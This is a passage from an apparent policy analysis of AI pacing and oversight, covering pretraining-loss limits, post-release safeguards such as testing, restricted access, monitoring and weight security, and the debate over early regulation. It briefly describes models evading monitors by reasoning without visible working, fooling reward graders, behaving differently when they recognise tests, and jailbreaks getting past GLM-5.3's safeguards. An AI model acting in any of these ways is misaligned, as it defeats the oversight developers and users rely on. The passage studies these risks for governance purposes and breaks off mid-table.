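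The most specific argument for limiting pretraining loss, instead of some general measure of ability, is that pretraining affects how much a model can reason without writing anything down. A monitor can read a model's plan for an attack if the model needs two pages of working to produce it, but not if a stronger base model can form the same plan without writing. The two models might get the same benchmark score, so a general measure of ability might not distinguish them. However, a loss limit would do little about the other two causes that Pachocki gives, because they depend on how companies train and use models after pretraining.

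Pachocki also argues that loss would work as a measure no matter how much of the research AI systems did, since a better training method lowers the loss whoever invented it. An employee of METR, speaking personally in a post that thezvi reproduces, argued that loss is a better basis for pacing than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A company with a training method as efficient as the one Magic reported could stay far below a compute threshold and still breach a loss limit.

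Pachocki doesn't give a value for the first limit, set a date for adopting it, or say who would judge whether a company has met the milestone. According to Davidmanheim, several people who defended the post online replied that they weren't making a specific proposal. There may not be much time to work out the details, because at the recent pace that Cotra and Denain estimate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

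### The four difficulties he named

Pachocki acknowledged four problems, which Larsen and colleagues list in their analysis for the AI Futures Project. One is that companies' losses are hard to compare. In an invented example, two companies test their models on the same 4,000 characters of text:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
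| Total loss | 800 | 840 |
| Loss per character | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop company B and let company A continue, although A's model predicts the text slightly better. Measuring loss per character instead of per token fixes this. The companies would also need to use the same test text, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily assemble one. The third party would have to keep the text out of everyone's training data and get access to each company's base model. thezvi suggests that comparisons between companies can wait, because how loss changes within one family of models matters most at first. Each company could then promise not to train a model whose loss is more than a certain amount below that of its latest model, though this would keep the leading company ahead.

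A developer also can't tell from a loss of 0.69 which safeguard to work on, as they could if the model failed a test of whether it refuses to help with a cyberattack.

The third difficulty is progress outside pretraining, which raised OpenAI's scores by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 at almost the same loss.

The last is that nobody knows how low the floor is, which affects how much compute it takes to reach a limit. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, as it did for MAI-Base-2. If the floor for OpenAI's models is 0.60, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 14 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.30, it takes only about twice as much. The same limit might therefore hold companies back for years or hardly at all, and it is equally unclear how much models could improve beyond it.

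### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's losses in return and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks the purpose of pacing is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His objection that loss misses reinforcement learning is the same as Pachocki's third difficulty. His second objection, as 凤凰网科技 reports it, is that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, and that this would cost almost nothing. Under a limit, a company that wants to continue has a reason to make its model look less capable than it is. Benchmarks usually have the opposite problem, because companies want high scores and may train for the test.

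Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. If a model can fool the program that grades it, training rewards it for doing so. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Doubling the number of environments without checking them more carefully would also double the number of flawed ones. Lorica adds, from the same reply, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

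The objection about reinforcement learning is strong against a limit that uses only loss, but weaker against Pachocki's wording, which allows other measurements. Kaplan wants to track three such measurements alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these could work together with a proposal by Amodei about the period after a new model finishes training.

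The measures become available at different times, which is a good reason to keep loss among them.

| Measure | When a company can first check it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining, with a forecast before it | Misses what later training adds |
| Ability of the finished model | After training | The company already has the model, and someone could steal it |
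| Ability to evade monitoring | After training | A model that can evade monitoring may also hide this in tests |
| Speed-up of AI research | Once staff have used the model for a while | Requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI |

Companies have some experience with the last measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September post, reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The share of work AI leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research, because an AI could lead a quarter of the projects without making the most important ones go faster.

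### The AI Futures Project's analysis

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with a lower loss than today's for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

The proposals include an example of how a company could cheat a limit on pretraining loss. It could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, its loss on any text with a Z would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but a company could do something less obvious. Suppose it trains a model to avoid one kind of token that makes up 1% of the test text, so that the probability of the correct token in those places drops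 from 50% to 0.01%. The loss there rises by 8.5 nats, which raises the average by 0.085. A model with a loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.785, and the company could later train it to use the missing tokens again.

To catch this, auditors would need to read the company's training programs and data. They might also train the model a little further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. Even honest companies could cause disputes, for example by training models to predict several tokens at once or by changing how they split text into tokens. It would be hard to tell whether a company had made such a change to improve its model or to avoid the limit.

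In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely affecting the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, although deliberately making a model do worse on a given set of text would be trivial. Larsen and colleagues likewise consider a loss limit harder to cheat than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because a loss is at least a definite number.

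Their other main worry is an overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. A loss limit would restrict finished models but not research into better training methods. If companies stay at 0.70 for six months while their methods and chip supplies keep improving fast enough to match OpenAI's recent pace, the first run after the limit could reach about 0.62. That step would be about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and testers would have had no models in between to study. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods, or a company could break its promise and catch up very quickly.

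Allowing post-training makes this overhang a bit smaller than it would be under a cap on all capabilities, because some of the progress goes into products while the cap is in place. Nearly every kind of slowdown leaves some overhang. For example, companies that delay using finished models build up a stock of stronger, unused models.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They argue that a delay gives researchers more time even if progress is faster afterwards, and that the overhang makes things worse only if the faster progress does more harm than the extra time does good. The jump might also never come, because companies might keep the limit or raise it gradually. The industry could correct the rules as people found ways around them. Leaving out post-training makes the limit incomplete, but it isn't harmful unless companies use the limit as an excuse to avoid other measures. They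 think a real standard would more likely make it easier to add limits on later training. Their support depends on a reasonable third party acting as judge, and they would be much more enthusiastic if the limit also covered research into pretraining methods.

Larsen also helped develop an alternative, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which would have companies record all their computing work, classify it and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, pacing reduces that share from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. This would slow the research itself without anyone having to predict what a given model can do. But companies could switch the compute back to research at any time, and someone has to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method couldn't reliably verify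 a slowdown if companies tried to cheat, but argue that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

### The White House accord and the missing judge

When Pachocki's post came out, Altman linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, he says the laboratories agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices to make their systems safer, and that a discussion about using loss could further these goals. He doesn't say the accord requires a loss limit. Amodei describes the accord as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators and doesn't mention a loss limit. By these accounts, the accord gives companies a reason to discuss a common measure but doesn't commit them to a value or to stopping.

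Embedded evaluators matter to a loss limit because they could do much of the judge's work. An outsider who sees only a published loss can't tell whether the company has manipulated it. An evaluator with an employee's access could run the shared test on the base model, read the training programs and find out whether the company was planning a run below the limit. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

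Evaluators can report a breach but can't punish one. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will require government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A limit agreed among a few companies also wouldn't bind anyone else.

### What the loss would have to predict

A loss limit meant only to slow AI down doesn't depend on knowing which abilities appear at which loss. It requires only that lower loss go with greater general ability and that companies have no equally fast way to improve. Loss tracks general ability fairly well within one company's models, but training after pretraining gives companies a large way around the limit. If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models also holds for the leading closed ones, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A limit that lasted two years would then gain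 about one year, the lower end of what Amodei hopes for. It would gain less if companies moved their pretraining effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects.

It is much harder to justify a particular loss value as the point where models become dangerous, because nobody has a record of predicting the loss at which dangerous abilities appear. If companies agree on a limit of 0.70 and the first model able to cause a catastrophe arrives at 0.74, they can build it without breaking the limit. They may also have taken the limit as a sign that models with a loss above 0.70 were safe. If the dangerous ability instead needs a loss of 0.60, the limit delays useful models, including the defensive ones that Pachocki wants.

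Larsen and colleagues avoid this problem because they think companies should slow down now, whatever the current loss is. They see the unknown floor and the lack of connection to practical tests as problems only for deciding when to apply a limit, so they don't worry much about either. But someone who thinks today's models are safe enough, and wants to stop only before a specific danger, needs to forecast when that danger will arrive, which can't yet be done from loss.

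Lifting the limit requires a prediction too. Researchers can test a new monitoring method on models at a loss of 0.70, but companies would lift the limit to train models below that, so someone has to judge whether the method will still work on those models. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Pachocki's idea of successive limits makes the judgement easier if the steps are small, because a method that works at 0.70 is more likely to work at 0.68 than at 0.62. Researchers could also test the method on older models to see whether it gets worse as loss falls. But a smooth decline in those tests wouldn't rule out a sudden failure in the next model. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

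## Safeguards that work after an unexpected capability appears

When a training run produces a capability that nobody forecast, the developer already has the model, so a limit on training comes too late. The developer and governments can still test the model, restrict who uses it, watch for misuse, withdraw it, and repair the systems it could attack. These measures require less foresight than a licence or a loss limit, but each still relies on some prediction.

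The Chinese company Z.ai had such a surprise in the summer of 2026 with GLM-5.3, which it built on the same base model as GLM-5.2. A loss limit could not have distinguished the two models. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* reports that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during post-training, and that scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled. The unexpected gain was partly Z.ai's doing, since it had trained the model on cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

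### Testing the finished model

The developer has to test first, because nobody else has the model when training ends. It should test before its own staff use the model widely, since an agent working inside the company may have access to the company's code and computers. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was long enough for automated tests but not for experts to spend weeks trying to build an attack with the model.

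Government testers have often started later. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released its weights. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That gave UK AISI and CAISI 11 days to test the model before its weights were due (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). If they had taken 22 days, as with GLM-5.2, they would have finished 11 days after that date.

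Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes compulsory government tests before the most advanced models are released. Testers would still find only what they look for. If Mythos Preview's unexpected ability had been designing toxins, Anthropic's Firefox test would have missed it. Testers don't need to know when a danger will arise, but they do need a good idea of what kind of danger it will be.

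Testing once isn't enough either. After a later version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the first version had failed, AISI warned that large jumps in capability don't always come with a new model release. All this evidence is weaker if models recognise tests, because they may behave differently when they think they aren't being tested.

### Who got Mythos Preview, and for how long

Once a test finds a dangerous capability, the developer can restrict access immediately by not releasing the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biggest worry from its internal tests was Mythos Preview's ability to turn software flaws into the components of an attack and then combine them into a complete one.

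Anthropic therefore offered the model only through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws. The aim, according to Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), was to give the software industry time to prepare. About 40 organisations had access in early May, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Adding members allows more software to be repaired, but it also gives attackers more places where they might steal a login.

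Anthropic could not stop other companies from catching up. Within weeks, OpenAI was offering more users GPT-5.5, which roughly matched the early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, and that the later version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. Anthropic therefore led by roughly four months of progress, though both estimates are uncertain. OpenAI still controlled GPT-5.5 and could block users or improve its safeguards.

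Z.ai gave up that control over GLM-5.3. It first limited the model to selected security partners. Baptista and Chen quote a researcher who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly delayed the release of a model's weights on safety grounds. The weights were public by early September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they cite CAISI's similar judgement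 that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

A restriction that lasts five months can be worthwhile if defenders use the time well. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models have made restrictions like Anthropic's pointless. That would be right if the restrictions were meant to keep the capability from attackers permanently.

### What defenders did with the time

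By 22 May, the programme's partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine, and so run a convincing copy of, for example, a bank's site. The library's developers have since patched it.

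Flaws were fixed much more slowly than they were found. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

If those 75 patches all came in the 45 days after the programme's launch, fixing the 3,900 or so serious flaws that Anthropic expects to confirm would take more than six years at the same pace. This estimate is too pessimistic, because most maintainers still had weeks left of the 90 days that researchers usually allow before publishing a flaw, and because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers don't announce. But Anthropic admits that maintainers are overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw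 takes two weeks to patch on average, so a volunteer who receives 20 and fixes them one at a time needs 40 weeks.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objects that Anthropic published too little detail for outsiders to check its figures. Anthropic replies that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Both points are reasonable, and the dispute should get easier to settle as more patches come out.

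Companies that fix their own code can work much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. So defenders could fix many flaws without access to Mythos Preview.

Attackers can learn from fixes too, and in open-source software the corrected code is often public before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A project that fixes flaws quickly but ships updates slowly gives attackers more fixes to learn from.

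It is hard to tell how much harm the head start prevented. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. But the weights had been out for little more than a month, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

### From discovery to spread, day by day

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the delay before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. The delay had shrunk from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the delay had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks.

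In this invented example, a developer finishes training a model on day 0. Three weeks of tests show that it can break into widely used software. The developer spends three more weeks arranging access for defenders, who start on day 42. Anthropic also took 42 days from first staff use to its announcement. If open-weight models catch up four to seven months after day 42, attackers get the same ability between about day 162 and day 252.

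Suppose that checking and reporting each flaw takes two weeks, and that most users install a patch within 45 days of its release. The maintainers patch two of the flaws in two weeks and take the full 90 days to patch the third.

| Step | Found early, patched quickly | Found early, patched slowly | Found late, patched quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders find the flaw | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 130 |
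| Maintainers receive the report | Day 74 | Day 74 | Day 144 |
| Patch is ready | Day 88 | Day 164 | Day 158 |
| Most users have the update | Day 133 | Day 209 | Day 203 |

Most users are safe from the first flaw at least 29 days before attackers get the ability. For the other two flaws, most users are safe more than 40 days before then if the gap is seven months, but if it is four months, attackers have more than 40 days to exploit each flaw. The defenders have to choose which flaws to fix first without knowing how long the gap will be.

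If the tests had missed the capability and the developer had released the model to everyone on day 42, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. Users would then have been exposed to each flaw for 91 to 167 days, except where the model's safeguards protected them.

Other defences take far longer than a patch. If a government started work on day 42 on a law that took two years to pass and apply, the law would take effect on about day 772, at least 17 months after the capability had spread. A government that wants such a defence in time has to start before any model has the capability, which means acting on a forecast.

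### Monitoring users and guarding the weights

While developers control a model, they can monitor how people use it. Classifiers, programs that sort requests into harmful and harmless, can flag a suspicious request in seconds, and staff can then block the account. For the trusted defenders using Mythos Preview, the classifiers monitor for misuse without blocking anything, according to *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of the system card. This makes sense because a defender testing an attack sends much the same requests as an attacker.

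Harmful requests are hard to pick out when they are rare. Suppose that 10 of a million daily requests are malicious. A classifier that catches nine of them, but also flags one harmless request in every thousand, sends reviewers about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the nine malicious requests. A new capability makes detection harder, because the developer has no examples of its misuse to train the classifier on. If the developer keeps records of conversations, staff can search them for misuse they missed once they know what to look for, though by then the harm may already have happened.

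None of these safeguards work once outsiders have the weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them. The public may not know about a theft. Security therefore has to be strong enough on the day training ends, when the developer may not yet know how valuable the model is or who will want to steal it.

Slowing down any copying of a model is a useful precaution. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the computers that hold it can send out only one gigabyte an hour, a thief needs about six weeks to copy all of it, which gives staff time to notice. But an employee with physical access could carry the files out on a disk.

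### Taking a model away

The US government tried withdrawal in June 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

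The shutdown took effect the same day, but defenders lost access to the models too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Limited access returned on 26 June, after Anthropic addressed the risks that concerned the government, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls four days later. A government considering such an order has to predict whether attackers or defenders will lose more.

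Government intervention also needs a suitable law. The Commerce Department used export controls, which mainly govern what foreigners may receive and barely address whether a model is safe. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Microsoft wants legislation to set out graduated powers in advance, from requiring extra tests and safeguards to limiting access to computing power if necessary.

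Restricting a model before its wide release causes less disruption because fewer people depend on it. The German broadcaster DW reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. But no order can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

### When a company has to report an incident

Incident reports are meant to warn the government quickly when something has gone wrong. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers of the largest models to file them, but set different deadlines. The table draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) for California and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) for New York. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

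| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline in an emergency | 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of an incident | Confirmation of an incident, or facts that make one reasonable to believe in |

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened. A company there could investigate for weeks before the 15-day reporting period began. New York's reporting trigger leaves less room for delay, although the company still decides what its evidence shows.

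Neither deadline would necessarily have applied to the discovery of Mythos Preview's abilities. New York's law covers catastrophic harm. It also covers loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, but only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer therefore has no incident to report if it finds a dangerous ability in testing before anyone has misused it, or if a thief has copied its weights but not yet used them to hurt anyone.

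New York partly closes this gap. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. If a company finds a capability just after sending a summary, the state might not hear of it for three months, which would use up most of a four-month lead.

The reports are more useful for preventing a second incident than the first. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that members of the public can also file them. This matters because users sometimes discover a model's capabilities before its developer does. Each report must also state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to find out.

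### Fines and lawsuits

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face these fines, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fines are for failing to report an incident or to follow the developer's own safety framework. They don't compensate victims, and the law gives victims no new right to sue.

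Victims may be able to sue under ordinary liability law, but a case can take years. They would have to show that the model contributed to the harm, which is difficult if an attacker also used other tools. In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether a careful developer would have foreseen the danger. A company that was surprised therefore has a better defence, and one that avoided looking for dangers might try the same defence.

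Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it was careful, removes this problem. But New York's definition of a catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A company with $500 million in revenue might be unable to pay for even the smallest such disaster, in which case it has less reason to fear a larger one. Liability prevents harm only if the company considers the possible cost before releasing the model, so it also depends on the company's forecast.

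### Defences that work against any model

Some defences work regardless of who built a model or whether its developer still controls it. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may need to order DNA from a manufacturer, which can check the customer's identity and compare the order with known pathogen and toxin sequences. Microsoft wants both checks to be stronger, and argues that governments and companies should strengthen such defences after a breakthrough, before it spreads more widely.

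Screening DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences applies however the buyer learned what to ask for, so it also protects against misuse of open-weight and stolen models. But an order for a model-designed toxin unlike any on the list might get through, and a buyer can split an order among several companies or find one that doesn't check. Adding a newly discovered sequence to a list may be quick, but getting every manufacturer in every country to use the list can take years.

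The best safeguards to put in place before an unexpected capability appears are those that help against many capabilities. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, can stop some break-ins no matter which model finds the password. Anthropic recommends it, along with detailed activity logs, because both improve security even if a particular patch arrives late.

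### What each tool needs to know in advance

The table compares these tools with those that act before or during training.

| Tool | What must be predictable | How far ahead | What remains after a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | That models with more training compute are more dangerous | Years | A list of large models to examine, but not small ones |
| Notice to a regulator | How much compute a run will use | Months | The regulator knows that the model exists |
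| Estimated dates for risk tiers | When a capability will arrive | A year or more | An agreed definition of the danger |
| If-then commitment | When safeguards will be ready | As long as they take to build | A promise to pause, if the company keeps it |
| Tests at intervals, with a safety buffer | How fast an ability can rise | One interval | An alarm, possibly too late |
| Licence or safety case before training | What the finished model could do | The whole of training | Any security that the licence required |
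| Loss limit | That lower loss brings greater ability | Months or years | A stop to further pretraining, but not to later training |
| Moving compute away from capabilities research | Which work makes models more capable | Months | A slower pace of further progress |
| Tests of the finished model | What kinds of danger to look for | Weeks or months, to design the tests | Most of their value, if testers look in the right place |
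| Restricted access | How soon others will catch up | Months | A head start for defenders |
| Monitoring | What misuse will look like | Days or weeks, to build a classifier | Records that staff can search again |
| Protection of weights | Who will try to steal the model | Months or years | Full protection if it holds, none after a theft |
| Power to withdraw a model | Whether attackers or defenders will lose more | Years to pass a law, hours to use it | Control of closed models, but not of downloaded weights |
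| Incident reporting | Which events are worth reporting | Years to pass a law, days to report | A warning that may prevent a second incident |
| Liability | What harm a court will blame on the developer | Before release | Compensation, up to what the company can pay |
| Patching | Which systems attackers will target | Weeks or months | Protection for users who have updated |
| Screening of DNA orders | Which sequences are dangerous | Years for wide adoption | Protection against listed sequences, whichever model the buyer used |

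## Whether unpredictability argues for acting early or waiting for evidence

People who agree that nobody can reliably forecast dangerous capabilities still disagree about what governments should do. Some want strict oversight now because a danger could arrive without warning, while others want governments to wait because a rule written now could target a danger that never comes.

### The case for early oversight

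Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argue for early oversight from three premises:

1. A model's loss improves smoothly, but a specific ability can improve suddenly, and nobody can test a model on every task. A dangerous ability can therefore arrive unnoticed.
2. Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use.
3. Models spread quickly, because developers publish them, rivals copy them and thieves steal them.

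They conclude that regulators should oversee a model during development, at release and afterwards.

The argument depends on all three premises. If models spread slowly, for example, a regulator could wait for the first sign of misuse and then order the developer to withdraw the model. But when Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week.

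Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, registration of the most advanced models and legal enforcement, possibly including licences to release or even develop a model. Unexpected abilities are a good reason to keep testing models after release, but a weaker reason to require a development licence, because licensing development depends on a forecast of the model's abilities. Anderljung and colleagues would have regulators assume that any new frontier model could be dangerous. This is cautious, but it makes developers of harmless models pay for precautions too.

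### Waiting for a trigger

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues that developers should promise strict safeguards only for models that reach a stated ability. He reasons that these safeguards are expensive, that models without dangerous abilities don't need them, and that people won't agree on when such abilities will arrive. He also assumes that tests can show when a model is getting close.

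His main example is a model that can guide someone with no relevant expertise through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, and would need a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help. Testers give the model easier tasks instead and treat its failure on them as a sign of safety.

Karnofsky admits that testers will probably never be able to rule out such an ability completely. He also warns that the most important dangers may be ones nobody has thought of, and that these commitments may not be ready in time if progress is fast. His partial answer to unforeseen dangers is that some safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, work against many dangers at once. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, adds that early release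 and repeated improvement may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

### Asking for better evidence first

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for "evidence-based" AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the group's view that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The group argues that because evidence about many AI risks is thin and a strict rule adopted by mistake would be harmful, governments should first learn more, especially about marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to that of existing technology.

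Casper and his co-authors reply that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Regulated companies can also influence officials by supplying large amounts of technical material, a problem that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) calls information capture.

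A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. If the chance of disaster on each flight had been 10%, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would still have been 39%.

Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. This is a good reason to check who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that the evidence on a particular AI risk is strong enough to act on.

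They make a more useful distinction between rules that limit what developers may do with AI and rules about how developers go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule and requiring a nutrition label is the second. Ignorance can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registration, risk assessments and incident reports.

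Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted a registry, testing and incident reporting, so the two groups disagree less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues object that the 2024 proposal didn't say how regulators should bring these about. They would make such measures compulsory now.

### Preparing for harm instead of restricting models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude instead from poor forecasts that governments should invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they argue that people can't establish most risks before a technology is in use. They also argue that limits on who can have powerful AI won't last, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper.

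Much of this is what they call "no regret" policy, which helps whatever AI turns out to do. They include early-warning systems, research on risks and whistleblower protection in this category. They admit that another part of their programme, making powerful AI widely available to defenders, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Their opposition to restrictions will therefore be much less convincing to someone who thinks such a system is likely soon.

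Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues for a middle course in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She reasons that a capability becomes much cheaper to reproduce once someone has achieved it, and that the best models show what attackers will soon be able to do. She concludes that society should strengthen its defences in the period before the capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer.

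Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, or forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the capability earlier. If a capability takes six months to spread and a reliable forecast comes three months before it first appears, defenders have nine months instead of six. Better forecasting is therefore useful in Toner's plan even if nobody uses it to stop a training run.

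Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse. She thinks defenders can prepare for what criminals will do with a copied model, but she is much less hopeful that they could adapt to a model that escapes human control.

### How the best choice changes with the chance of warning

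In an invented example, a government sees a 20% chance that AI will give attackers a certain dangerous ability within a few years. It has three options:

- **Act now:** Strict safeguards cost $10 billion and prevent all the damage. If the ability never arrives, the government has spent the money needlessly.
- **Wait:** If a warning comes in time, the government pays $10 billion for the same safeguards. Otherwise, attacks cause $100 billion in damage.
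- **Prepare:** The government spends $2 billion now on general defences, which halve the damage from attacks that come without warning. If a warning comes in time, it also buys the strict safeguards.

With a 50% chance of warning, the average cost of waiting is 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100), or $11 billion.

| Chance of a warning in time | Act now ($ billion) | Wait ($ billion) | Prepare ($ billion) | Cheapest |
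|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 3.8 | 4.8 | Wait |
| 70% | 10 | 7.4 | 6.4 | Prepare |
| 50% | 10 | 11.0 | 8.0 | Prepare |
| 30% | 10 | 14.6 | 9.6 | Prepare |
| 10% | 10 | 18.2 | 11.2 | Act now |

As the chance of warning falls, the best choice moves from waiting to preparing and then to acting now. It also depends on whether victims can recover. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger amounts of damage.

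| Damage if no warning comes | Best choice at a 10% chance of warning | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
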